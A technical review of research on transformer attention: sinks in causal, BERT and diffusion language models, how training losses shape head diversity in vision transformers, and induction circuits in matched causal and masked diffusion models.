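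The sink in GPT-2 has been traced to the query bias, a term added to every token's query. The first feed-forward network greatly enlarges a few components of the first position's vector. The keys that heads compute from this vector align with the query bias, so the first token gets a high score whatever the current word is. Setting the query biases to zero reduced the attention the first token receives to 25.1%. Many other causal models develop sinks without a query bias, so this explanation does not apply to all causal models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) finds that a sink forms at the first position even in models trained without a special start token.

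The causal mask may explain why the first token draws so much attention, since it is the only one visible to every query. In BERT, all tokens are visible to each other, but SEP is always present and never masked in training. The same is true of CLS, so this does not explain why the middle layers attend more to SEP. One possible reason is that BERT also uses CLS for a second training task, predicting whether the second passage really follows the first. The loss for this task applies to one summary vector, much like the image-level losses in vision. In the last layer, CLS attends about as broadly as if it spread its attention evenly over 49 tokens, which Clark and colleagues attribute to this second task.

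Sinks also affect comparisons between heads. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer of BERT tend to have similar attention maps. They suggest that attention dropout, which randomly removes attention weights during training, may encourage this similarity. Part of it may also come from the large share of attention that these heads all give to SEP.

The effect of removing a sink depends on whether one removes the head or the token. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off heads that attend strongly to the start token has little effect. Hiding the sink token, however, makes the softmax shift the head's attention to other tokens. Oskin found that in two layers of Mistral-7B, spreading a head's sink attention over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching off the head.

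### Moving sinks in masked diffusion models

Large masked diffusion models let researchers study attention sinks in modern language models that have no causal mask. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) examined LLaDA-8B, which its developers trained from scratch; Dream-7B, which started from the weights of a causal model; and MMaDA-8B, a text and image model built from LLaDA. They counted a token as a sink in a head when its average incoming attention exceeded that of the other tokens by a fixed threshold.

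LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA all have attention sinks, but some of them move. In LLaDA, a sink often stays in place for several steps and then disappears. The main sink tends to shift to the right as the model fills in the text, and in some deep heads, the masked and unmasked tokens have separate sinks. Dream's sinks often start at the rightmost masked token and move left, especially in the early layers. MMaDA's sinks mostly stay in place. Whitespace and mask tokens are the most common sinks in all three models.

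Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, compared the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream with two causal models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They summed attention over all heads and layers and tracked the average position of the sinks during generation. This position hardly changed in the causal models, while its variance was orders of magnitude larger in the diffusion models. They describe a drift from earlier to later positions, which seems to conflict with the leftward movement that Rulli and colleagues found in Dream. The two studies may both be right, since Rulli and colleagues looked at individual heads and found this movement mainly in early layers.

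Some of this contrast follows from how the models generate text. In a causal model, adding a token at the end cannot change the vectors of earlier tokens, so the first token's keys stay the same. A diffusion model recomputes every token at every step, and a mask token that serves as a sink stops being a mask token once the model fills in the word. A moving sink alone therefore does not show that the heads have learned a different function.

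Rulli and colleagues blocked attention to the strongest sinks during generation to test how much the models depend on them. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| LLaDA-8B | 76% | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| MMaDA-8B | 54% | 53% | 54% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (causal) | 85% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

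On a set of programming problems, Llama's score fell from 66% to zero with one sink blocked, while none of the diffusion models got worse. Rulli and colleagues suggest that attention in both directions gives information other routes through these models. The decoding procedure may also help, because a diffusion model first fills in the tokens it predicts with the most confidence and can postpone those that the missing sink affects.

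The test was stricter for Llama than for the diffusion models. For the diffusion models, Rulli and colleagues chose which sinks to block from the attention at the previous step, so a sink that had just moved could be missed. For Llama, they used the attention of the latest token, and Llama's sink does not move. Most sinks in LLaDA last for several steps, so this difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it may make the diffusion models look somewhat more robust than they are.

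### Attention floating and retrieval heads

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, use the term "attention floating" for sinks that are spread over several tokens and shift across both steps and layers. They averaged attention over the heads in each layer of two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared the result with two causal models, Llama and Qwen. The start token alone absorbed a large share of the attention in most layers of the causal models, while all the floating tokens together absorbed a smaller share in the diffusion models.

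Newlines made up 61% of the floating tokens and end-of-text markers 29%. Mask tokens made up 2%, compared with 37% of LLaDA's sinks and 32% of Dream's in the study by Rulli and colleagues. The studies used different prompts, and averaging over heads can hide a sink that only a few heads use, so these shares are not fixed properties of the models.

To find out why heads attend to these tokens, Dai and colleagues split the score between a query and a key into the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them:

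q·k = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ

In the middle layers of LLaDA, both the length term and the angle favour floating tokens. After about layer 20, the length term is smaller for floating tokens than for other tokens, so only the angle still favours them. Attention in these later layers is more evenly divided between floating tokens and words with content.

Dai and colleagues also looked for retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant passage in a long context while the model generates its answer, and found them mainly in the middle and deep layers. They take this as support for the view that diffusion models characteristically progress from structure to content. But Oskin found the heads that copy from distant text in layers 15 to 22 of the 32 layers in Mistral-7B, a causal model, so the position of retrieval heads does not distinguish diffusion models from causal ones.

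Retrieved documents raised the average score on question-answering tasks by 25.7 points for LLaDA and 13.2 for Dream, compared with 7.4 for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen. Dai and colleagues attribute the larger gains to attention floating, but they did not test this by removing or fixing the floating tokens. LLaDA had the lowest score without documents, so it had the most room to improve. The four models also differ in their training data, which could affect how well they use documents.

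### Giving a diffusion model a fixed sink

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured the length of the value vectors of 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 normal tokens from each of LLaDA and Dream. The average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for normal tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. Attending to a sink therefore adds less to a head's output than attending to a normal token, which is consistent with the idea that a head attends to sinks in order to do nothing.

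These lengths are still well above zero. If a head in LLaDA gave 90% of its attention to an average sink, the sink would contribute a vector of length 2.1, while the other 10% could contribute at most about 0.8. However, the sink's contribution is nearly the same for every query, so it acts more like a constant than like query-specific information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes sinks adding a shared bias to every token in this way in models that process video, audio and text.

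Zhang and colleagues then trained small diffusion models with one extra token that attends only to itself but that all other tokens can attend to. This token became a stable sink with short value vectors in the middle layers. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model that started from Qwen2.5, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, rose from 35.2% to 48.9%. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which also trained on more text, it rose from 59.5% to 61.3%. A few other scores fell slightly, and Zhang and colleagues did not test larger models.

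The extra token worked about as well at the end of the sequence as at the front, which is consistent with the model having no causal mask. It also worked with its value vectors fixed at zero, so its benefit cannot come from information it stores. These results are compatible with the experiment that blocked sinks, because a diffusion model can replace a lost sink but may still perform better with a dedicated one.

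### Differences other than the loss

BERT-base and GPT-2 small both have 144 heads and slightly more than 100 million parameters, so size cannot explain much of the difference in their heads. The models also differ in their attention mask, special tokens and training text, and BERT has a second training task. The surveys used pairs of paragraphs as input for BERT but single sentences for GPT-2, and single sentences have less room for repeated phrases. These comparisons therefore cannot show how much of the difference in heads comes from predicting the next token rather than a masked one.

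The diffusion models LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA all combine attention in both directions with a loss on masked tokens, yet their sinks behave in three different ways. Rulli and colleagues attribute Dream's reliance on position to its origin as a causal model. Dream also still uses each position to predict the token after it, as a causal model does. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports that LLaDA fills in text mostly from left to right, whereas Dream's order is more flexible. LLaDA's left-to-right order could explain why its main sink tends to move right.

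The sink studies of large diffusion models also cover only part of the family. LLaDA and Dream were trained with masks spread over the whole sequence. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) lists newer models that work in blocks of 32 tokens, including LLaDA2.0, with up to 100 billion parameters, and Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion. There appears to be no published count of previous-token, next-token or syntactic heads in LLaDA or Dream to compare with the surveys of BERT and GPT-2.

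## Experiments that change the training loss of a vision transformer

Several groups have trained vision transformers with different losses or different choices of hidden patches, keeping most other things fixed, to separate the effect of the loss from the other differences between released models. Their results confirm that the loss affects how heads attend. But a patch-level loss does not always produce diverse heads, and some image-level losses do produce them. Whether homogeneous heads harm a model is also less clear than the early studies suggested.

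### Combining a contrastive and a reconstruction loss

Park and colleagues trained ViTs on a weighted sum of SimMIM's reconstruction loss and MoCo v3's contrastive loss:

L = (1 − λ) L_MIM + λ L_CL

At λ = 0 the model is SimMIM, and at λ = 1 it is MoCo. In the model with λ = 0.2, attention in the early layers depends on the query, as in SimMIM, while attention in the last layers collapses onto the shape of the main object, as in MoCo. The combined models also outperform both SimMIM and MoCo on ImageNet, with a linear classifier on frozen features and after fine-tuning.

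The reconstruction term does not prevent late collapse, even though the model still has to predict different pixels for each hidden patch. It can do so despite the collapse because skip connections carry each token's own vector past the attention heads. The value of λ is a poor guide to which loss has more influence, since the two losses have different scales. Attention was measured at only one intermediate value of λ, so it is unknown whether collapse sets in gradually or suddenly as λ rises.

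Park and colleagues kept MoCo's contrastive loss and used attention masks to confine each head to a window around the query. Smaller windows lowered accuracy with a linear classifier but raised it after fine-tuning, the usual pattern for models trained with masked image modeling. A small window also prevents complete collapse, because distant patches whose windows do not overlap cannot share an attention map. The benefit of masked image modeling in fine-tuning may therefore come partly from local attention, which the architecture can also impose on a contrastive model.

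### Changing which patches are hidden

In a smaller intervention, Xie and colleagues trained SimMIM models with the same reconstruction loss, varying only the masking ratio and the size of the hidden squares. They described each setting by AvgDist, the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one. For an isolated hidden square, this is about a sixth of its width, or roughly 5 pixels for a square 32 pixels wide. Larger values require larger squares or a masking ratio high enough for neighbouring squares to merge.

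Fine-tuning accuracy was highest when AvgDist was between about 10 and 20 pixels, and attention distance was short in the same range. This is a little surprising, since attention might be expected to be most local when the hidden pixels are closest to visible ones. Xie and colleagues do not explain the pattern. They used a Swin transformer, whose heads attend only within windows, so this range may not apply to a plain ViT.

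Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection*, trained MAE's ViT-Base on about 100,000 images of real faces, always hiding 75% of the patches but varying which ones. A separate program divided each face into regions such as the eyes, nose and hair, and they used these regions to choose the hidden patches in five ways. The table compares head diversity, measured by KL divergence, and the average score for detecting deepfakes in datasets the models had not seen (area under the curve for single frames).

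| Patches hidden | Head diversity | Deepfake detection |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Reference | 74.19% |
| Facial features first, leaving mainly skin and background | Lower than random | 73.80% |
| The same share of every region | Lower than random | 75.43% |
| One whole region, then others at random | Higher than random | 75.01% |
| One whole region, then the same share of the others | Between the previous two | 76.11% |

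Hiding a whole region of the face makes the attention heads more diverse, probably because the model cannot always use the same region. Hiding an equal share of every region makes them less diverse, perhaps because the visible patches then always contain a similar mix of regions.

The mask also affects attention distance. When mainly skin and background stay visible, attention is global from the first layer. Hiding one whole region and then random patches makes attention in layers 3 to 8 more global than purely random masking does. Under random masking, attention becomes more global with depth, which Wang and colleagues compare to supervised ViTs. SimMIM trained on ImageNet doesn't show this progression. The training images may partly explain the difference, because faces resemble each other far more than ImageNet pictures do.

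All five models minimize the same squared error on hidden pixels. The differences between their heads show that the effect of reconstruction training depends on the mask, which determines what information the model has to combine.

### Matching regions as well as pictures

EsViT keeps DINO's image-level loss and adds a loss on regions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning*, designed it for transformers such as Swin, which merge neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper. For each region i in the student's crop, the method finds the region j* in the teacher's crop with the most similar feature vector. The added loss is

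L_R = −(1/T) Σᵢ p(j*) · log p(i)

where T is the number of regions, p(i) is the student's probability distribution for region i, and p(j*) is the teacher's distribution for the matching region.

The last-layer heads of a DINO ViT pick out the main object, but those of the Swin model did not when it was trained with DINO's loss alone. After Li and colleagues added the region loss, different heads attended to more distinct areas. They suggest that each region has to be matched under many different crops and that different heads handle different parts of this matching. They show example attention maps but do not measure diversity over a dataset.

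They measured how well the features distinguish regions by making a flipped and recoloured copy of each picture and matching every region to the most similar one in the copy. The Swin model matched 66% of regions correctly when trained with DINO's loss alone and 91% with the region loss added. A plain ViT trained with DINO reached 95% without any region loss, and adding a version of the region loss to a plain ViT did not improve ImageNet accuracy, so the benefit of a region-level loss depends on the architecture.

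The 95% figure also helps to interpret attention collapse. DINO's patch tokens remain easy to tell apart even though its late heads have collapsed. Li and colleagues attribute this to features that pass directly from lower to higher layers.

### Copying features from another model

In *Contrastive Learning Rivals Masked Image Modeling in Fine-tuning via Feature Distillation*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a student model from random weights to reproduce a trained teacher's output vector for every patch. Both models receive the same crop. The loss is therefore patch-level, even if the teacher was trained with an image-level loss.

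The experiment used DINO, DeiT and CLIP as teachers. In the deep layers of all three, the heads have nearly the same attention distance and similar attention maps, as measured by cosine similarity. These measurements provide some of the missing evidence on CLIP. The students' heads vary more in attention distance, and their maps are less alike. The students' average attention also has more diagonal stripes, which indicate attention at fixed displacements from the query, as in offset local heads.

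Distillation raised fine-tuning accuracy on ImageNet by 1.0 point for DINO, 1.2 for DeiT and 2.0 for CLIP. It added only 0.2 points for MAE, whose heads were already diverse. Wei and colleagues see this as a sign that distillation and masked image modeling have overlapping effects.

Another comparison comes close to isolating the effect of applying the loss to the CLS vector rather than the full feature map. The original CLIP model had an accuracy of 82.9%. A student that copied only its CLS vector reached 81.7%, and one that copied its full feature map reached 84.3%. The order was the same with DINO and DeiT as teachers. Wei and colleagues report no attention measurements for the students that copied only the CLS vector, so the comparison covers accuracy but not head types.

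Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Distillation*, dispute that distillation itself makes heads diverse. The student in Wei and colleagues' experiments had a relative position bias, a learned adjustment to attention scores that depends on the displacement between two patches, while the teachers were standard ViTs without this bias. When Shi and colleagues gave student and teacher the same encoder, with at most a linear layer on top of the student, diversity hardly increased and sometimes fell. With DeiT as the teacher, the student's late layers collapsed too.

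The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Wei and colleagues also trained students with absolute position embeddings. These students still had more diagonal patterns than their teachers and were almost as accurate (84.0% with CLIP as the teacher). But Wei and colleagues also report that the relative position bias, shared across layers, spreads out the attention distances in the deeper layers. Distillation may therefore encourage attention to relative positions, while much of the diversity in attention distance in the deeper layers comes from the bias.

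Shi and colleagues found a similar effect for decoders. When they added a decoder of extra attention layers on top of the student, the student's encoder became more diverse, but the decoder, which researchers discard after training, behaved like the teacher's collapsed last layers.

Shi and colleagues also gave the student masked images, in a setup like SimMIM's, and had it predict the teacher's features instead of pixels. This produced no more diversity than copying the features directly. They conclude that the diversity of masked models comes mainly from reconstructing low-level detail. Their result doesn't fit a simple division between image-level and patch-level losses, because a patch-level loss can reproduce collapsed attention if its targets come from a collapsed model.

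Shi and colleagues' conclusion may be too general. iBOT also predicts features for masked patches, and its deep layers have higher NMI than DINO's. One difference is that iBOT's teacher develops together with the student, while Shi and colleagues used a fixed teacher that had already collapsed.

Hybrid Distill trains a student with two teachers. The student learns to match the final features of DeiT or CLIP in its last layer, and MAE's query–key scores in the two layers before it. NMI rises in those two layers, while the heads of the last layer still attend to similar tokens. Researchers can therefore control collapse in individual layers without changing the encoder's architecture.

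### Heads in DINOv2 and DINOv3

In the original DINO, mutual information drops in the late layers. This drop is absent in DINOv2 and DINOv3, which add iBOT's masked-patch loss to DINO's, but the small combined model of Park and colleagues does collapse in its last layers. Mixed objectives therefore do not always affect the last layers in the same way. The models differ in their patch targets (pixels or a teacher's features), size and amount of training, and no published experiment separates these factors.

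The balance between the two losses can also shift during training. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) reports that the developers of DINOv3 saw patch outputs become more similar to the CLS token and lose local information over long training runs. They added a loss called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. A patch-level loss alone was evidently not enough to preserve local detail at this scale.

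The training schedule affects where local heads occur. *Growing to See* (2026) compares ordinary DINOv3-style training with two methods that add layers during training. In the ordinary model, attention is most local around layer 11, where NMI also peaks clearly. In the grown models, attention is most local around layers 3 to 6, then becomes broader and mostly less dependent on the query in later layers. All of these models use the same type of loss, so the depth of a local layer does not reliably indicate the objective.

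DINOv3's heads appear to be more specialised than DINOv2's, at least in one respect. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) examines directions in the key vectors that interfere with finding objects. In the last layer of DINOv3's ViT-Base, these directions account for 68–85% of the keys in five heads and 36–46% in the other seven. In DINOv2's ViT-Base, the share is 44–66% in every head. DINOv3's least affected head can find objects as well as all heads together after a correction for these directions, while no single head in DINOv2 can.

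Information about shape also seems to be spread across DINOv2's heads. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) tested how well the output of each of the 16 heads in layer 20 of a DINOv2 ViT-Large predicts the angles of finger joints. Each head's output explained between 40% and 48% of the variation, and no head specialised in a particular joint. The heads may still have different attention maps, since different patches can contain evidence about the same hand.

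In DINOv3, some late heads differ clearly in attention distance. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) distinguishes heads that carry position information forward from heads that rebuild it. In layers 6 to 11 of the ViT-Base, the leading rebuilding heads attend 0.87 patches nearer on average than the carrying heads, and their entropy is 0.30 nats lower. Each group contains only one or two heads, so this result describes only a few heads.

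### Losses that assign regions to heads

*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* changes DINOv2's objective to make its heads attend to different places. The experiments use a ViT-Large with registers and 16 heads per layer, trained from scratch on ImageNet. For each image, the method draws a random box and finds the five last-layer heads with the most attention inside it. It switches off the other 11 heads and multiplies the selected heads' outputs by 16/5 to compensate.

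The inside-focus loss compares the student's output from these heads with the teacher's output for a crop of the box. The student still receives the whole picture, so the selected heads have to provide what the teacher gets from the crop. The outside-focus loss selects the heads that attend most to the area around the box, and the teacher receives the picture with the box masked. The full loss is

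L = (1 − w_in − w_out) L_DINO + w_in L_in + w_out L_out + L_iBOT + 0.1 L_KoLeo

where L_KoLeo encourages the vectors of different images to spread out. With both w_in and w_out at zero, this is DINOv2's own loss. In the main experiment, both are 0.05.

Averaged over ImageNet, the unmodified model's heads mostly attend to the centre of the image. With the new losses, different heads attend to different places, and some give the centre little attention. The average entropy of a head, scaled so that uniform attention has an entropy of 1, falls from 0.8841 to 0.7492. The entropy of the heads' combined map hardly changes, from 0.9265 to 0.9166, so together the heads still cover most of the image. The difference between the two entropies, which measures how much the heads' attention maps differ, roughly quadruples from 0.042 to 0.167.

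Both new losses are image-level, because they compare one output vector from the student with one from the teacher. An image-level loss therefore does not always produce homogeneous heads. An ordinary image-level loss does not reward heads for dividing up the picture, whereas this one switches most of them off and requires the rest to describe a particular region. Because the loss rewards specialisation almost directly, the experiment provides little evidence about which head types would develop without this intervention.

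The more diverse heads separate objects from background better when their attention maps are used directly as masks. On a set of segmented ImageNet pictures, the overlap score rises from 63.67% to 67.29%. Linear classification accuracy falls slightly, from 82.6% to 81.8%. When a trained linear classifier segments the pictures from the model's features, neither version has a clear advantage. The losses seem to improve the attention maps more than the information in the features.

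### Whether homogeneous heads do harm

Park and colleagues link attention collapse to two weaknesses of contrastive models. First, after fine-tuning, these models do better than masked models at small sizes but worse at large sizes, which Park and colleagues attribute to redundant heads and layers. Second, contrastive models do worse at tasks that need a prediction for every part of a picture, such as object detection. Xie and colleagues found that a supervised model estimated poses better without its last layers, which seems to support the same view.

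Late layers may instead be specialised for the pretraining task, whether or not their heads are alike, which would also fit that test. Park and colleagues' own results provide some support for this explanation. They replaced the last layers of pretrained models with newly initialised ones, then fine-tuned the models on ImageNet. This did little damage to SimMIM, whose late heads are diverse, but had a larger effect on MoCo, whose late heads are homogeneous. They ran this experiment only once per setting. They also found that linear classifiers do worse on SimMIM's last layers than on its middle ones, because the last layers act as a decoder.

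Diverse late layers can thus contribute little to a new task, and homogeneous ones can be useful. MoCo's last layers help with classification, which resembles its pretraining task because both need one summary of the whole image. Specialisation explains both this and the result on poses, while homogeneity alone would predict that MoCo's last layers are also dispensable.

Xie and colleagues also shuffled the pretrained layers before fine-tuning, and the results fit this explanation. On pose estimation, the masked model's score fell by 0.3 points, from 75.5 to 75.2, and the supervised model's score fell by 0.9, from 75.8 to 74.9. The supervised model's layers seem to have more distinct functions, even though the heads within its last layers are more alike.

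The combined loss provides a more direct check on dense prediction. Park and colleagues fine-tuned three models to classify species (iNaturalist 2018) and to segment scenes (ADE20K):

| Model | Species accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| SimMIM (λ = 0) | 62.1% | 35.4% |
| Combined (λ = 0.2) | 68.8% | 42.2% |
| MoCo (λ = 1) | 66.2% | 39.7% |

MoCo beats SimMIM at segmentation here, contrary to the general claim about dense prediction. The comparison may be unfair to SimMIM, since Wei and colleagues list a score of 47.6% for it on the same dataset. But the best of the three models has collapsed late layers, so this collapse alone does not prevent good segmentation.

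Gains in accuracy after distillation do not require more diverse heads either. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a student with the same architecture as DeiT scored 47.7 on COCO object detection, compared with 46.9 for DeiT, although the student's heads were hardly more diverse. With DeiT, CLIP or MAE as the teacher, students trained with Wei and colleagues' method scored no higher than these plain students. EsViT's region loss made attention more varied but did not change a small Swin model's detection score of 46.2. Among the face models, masking an equal share of every region gave less diverse heads than random masking but better deepfake detection.

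The best evidence that late collapse can be harmful comes from Hybrid Distill. Shi and colleagues distilled a student model from DeiT, varied which of its layers were also trained to match MAE's query–key scores, and measured object detection performance on COCO.

| Layers that copied MAE's scores | Detection score |
|---|---|
| None | 47.5 |
| 1–3 | 47.4 |
| 5–7 | 48.3 |
| 9–11 | 49.8 |
| 10–11 | 50.0 |
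| 11 only | 49.2 |
| 1–11 | 48.8 |

The gain is largest in the layers where collapse normally occurs. Supervising attention in those layers does not explain the gain by itself, because copying DeiT's own scores reduced the result to 46.8. Adding MAE as a teacher was not enough either, since copying both models' final features in the last layer gave only 47.7.

MAE's query–key scores differ across heads, but they also reflect what MAE has learned about which patches are related, and this could help with detection even if the heads were equally alike. A cleaner test would make the late heads differ without giving them information from another model. The focusing losses come closest to this. They improved the attention maps but did not consistently improve trained segmentation.

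## Experiments that train or convert matched causal and masked language models

The surveys of BERT, GPT-2 and LLaDA compared models that differ in many ways. A few experiments make a fairer comparison by training causal and masked models on the same text or by converting one kind into the other. In small models, masked training produces an induction circuit that copies from both directions. Converting a large causal model into a diffusion model moves much of its computation into earlier layers, at least on some tasks. However, causal and masked models differ in their attention mask as well as their loss, and no published study appears to have measured heads in models that vary one without the other.

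### Induction in matched models

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi trained small causal and masked diffusion models from scratch on the same educational web pages. The models have one, two or three layers with 16 heads each and no feed-forward networks, which makes it easier to trace what each head does. At each depth, they trained three models of each kind from different random starting points, for 250,000 steps.

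Their test for induction uses 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The diffusion model fills in hidden tokens in one copy while the other copy stays visible. The causal model predicts the same tokens in the second copy from everything before them. The induction score is the log probability of the correct token minus its log probability in a sequence without the repeat, measured in nats (natural-log units). A score of 4 means the repeat makes the correct token about 55 times as probable.

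With one layer, neither kind of model learns induction. With two or three layers, both learn it abruptly after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 steps, the diffusion models first. The two-layer diffusion models score 4.13 nats when they copy forward, from the first half to the second, and 4.07 in reverse. The two-layer causal models score 3.46 forward and cannot copy in reverse.

The diffusion models' advantage comes from having context on both sides of the hidden token. Catruna and Radoi varied which neighbours within four tokens were hidden, keeping the total number of masks constant. With only the left neighbours visible, the two-layer diffusion models score 2.23 nats, well below the causal models. With both sides visible, they score 4.39 nats, close to the sum of their scores for each side alone.

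The low one-sided score does not show that a masked loss is worse for learning induction. The loss covers only the masked tokens, a little over a third of the total on average, so the diffusion models made far fewer predictions per training step. They also had to learn to use context on both sides with the same number of heads. Longer training alone might not close the gap, since induction scores peaked at around 150,000 steps.

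### A circuit that copies from either direction

Suppose one copy contains the tokens X A Y, and the other contains X, a mask token and Y. In the first layer, a previous-token head and a next-token head add information about each position's neighbours to its vector, so the vectors of A and the mask token both record that X is on the left and Y is on the right. In the second layer, some induction heads at the mask token match the left neighbour and others match the right. Both kinds attend to A, whichever copy comes first, and raise its probability at the masked position.

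A causal induction head can use the visible current token to search for an earlier occurrence. In a diffusion model, every hidden position starts with the same mask embedding, so the first-layer heads have to supply the information for the query as well as the key. The weights confirm this, since the match adds 2.7 to 8.3 to the attention score when an induction head's own first-layer pathway supplies both query and key, while no other combination adds more than 2.4. This difference in the query follows from hiding the token to be predicted, whereas the next-token heads need attention in both directions.

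Catruna and Radoi tested the circuit by replacing one head's output at a time with its average over sequences without a repeat. For this test they used versions of the diffusion models without LayerNorm, a rescaling step that makes the contributions of different heads hard to separate, so the scores differ somewhat from those above. The table gives the range over three models at each depth, in nats.

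| Layers | Forward score | Drop without the previous-token head | Drop without the next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.54–3.88 | 2.07–2.47 | 1.62–2.11 |
| 3 | 4.51–4.73 | 3.00–3.30 | 2.16–3.30 |

The two drops can add up to more than the full score because both replacements disrupt the same copying step. All six models have one dominant head of each kind in the first layer and four or five induction heads in the second. These induction heads give 25% to 70% of their attention to the correct source token, while the next-highest head gives about 3%.

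In another test, the model must fill the gap between X and Y, but the two sides support different answers. The prompt contains X A Q, which matches on the left and supports A, and J B Y, which matches on the right and supports B. The model gives A and B nearly equal probability, with a difference in log probability between −0.01 and 0.32, compared with 2.1 to 2.8 when both passages support A. Removing the previous-token head shifts the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifts it towards A, so each pathway can influence the prediction by itself.

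The circuit also includes weaker first-layer heads that attend two positions to the left or right, and removing one of them lowers the score by 0.4 to 0.7 nats. The score rises from 2.28 nats with one matching neighbour on each side of the hidden token to 4.29 with two, and longer matches add almost nothing.

Diffusion models also learn to estimate what fraction of the sequence is masked, which a causal model has no use for. A linear model can predict this fraction from a single token's vector after the first attention layer, although the diffusion model never receives it as an input. When Catruna and Radoi copied this signal from a heavily masked sequence into a lightly masked one, the model's predictions became less certain. The increase averaged about 40% of the difference in uncertainty between the two sequences.

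These experiments used random tokens and small models without feed-forward networks. It is unknown whether LLaDA or Dream uses the same circuit, or how much the circuit contributes to learning from ordinary text.

### Training data and the formation of induction heads

Catruna and Radoi gave both kinds of model the same text, which matters because the data can determine whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, showed this with two-layer causal models and text in which they controlled how often token pairs recur. They varied frequency, which is the share of tokens that have already occurred with some token B after them, and reliability, which is the probability that B follows again.

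Induction heads form only when both are high enough. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the boundary as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If a tenth of the tokens are repeats of this kind, then by the formula B must follow again about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. In the actual runs at that frequency, they formed at 30% but not at 20%. Reliability matters more than frequency, since no induction heads formed when B followed again only 10% of the time, however common the repeats were. Even very frequent and reliable repeats did not produce heads that attend in the induction pattern in artificial languages where each token is independent of the one before.

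The time at which the heads appear also depends on the batch size B, in sequences, and the context length C, in tokens:

tokens until induction heads form = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. For the batch size and sequence length that Catruna and Radoi used, the formula predicts about 2,000 steps, far fewer than the 8,000 to 24,000 they observed. The formula may not apply to their setup, because their learning rate rose gradually over the first 10,000 steps and their models lacked feed-forward networks.

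*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how long induction heads take to form. Its simplified two-layer causal model reads a list of items with labels and has to give the label of one item. Three parameters are enough for an induction head. One makes each label attend to its item, another makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the last copies that label to the output. Muşat and colleagues prove that the training time needed for the induction head to form grows with the square of the context length.

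By contrast, Aoyama and colleagues found that in natural text, models with longer contexts needed fewer updates. The two results are compatible because a longer list only adds wrong answers to choose from, while a longer passage of natural text contains more repeated pairs and gives the model more predictions to learn from in each update.

All of these results are for causal models. A masked model can also use a repeat later in the text to predict a hidden token, so the same data may offer more opportunities to learn induction. This could be one reason the diffusion models learned it first.

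### Converting a causal model into a diffusion model

Training a large diffusion model from scratch is expensive, so some developers start with a causal model and continue training it on masked text. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compare two such models with their originals. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA from those of LLaMA-2-7B. Each converted model has the same basic architecture as its original.

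Kong and colleagues look for the connections that matter most for a task. A connection, or edge, links the output of one component, such as an attention head or feed-forward network, to the input of a later one. The researchers change a detail of the prompt that determines the correct answer, and use gradients to estimate how much each edge contributes to the resulting change in output. They keep the 1,000 most important edges in each model.

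Edge overlap is the number of edges that both models have in this set, divided by the number that occur in at least one of the two sets. The depth measure is the average layer, weighted by importance:

depth = Σ l·A(l) / Σ A(l)

where A(l) is the total importance of the components in layer l. A lower value means that the important computation happens earlier.

The experiments used four tasks. In indirect object identification, the model reads that John and Mary went to a store and that John gave a toy to someone, and it has to name Mary. In the second task, it has to give a year later than one in the prompt. In Countdown, it has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) to make 24 from 4, 6 and 8. In the infilling task, it has to supply a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence. In the table, "Qwen" stands for Qwen2.5 and Dream, and "LLaMA" for LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA.

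| Task | Pair | Edge overlap | Depth before conversion | Depth after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
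| Infilling | LLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

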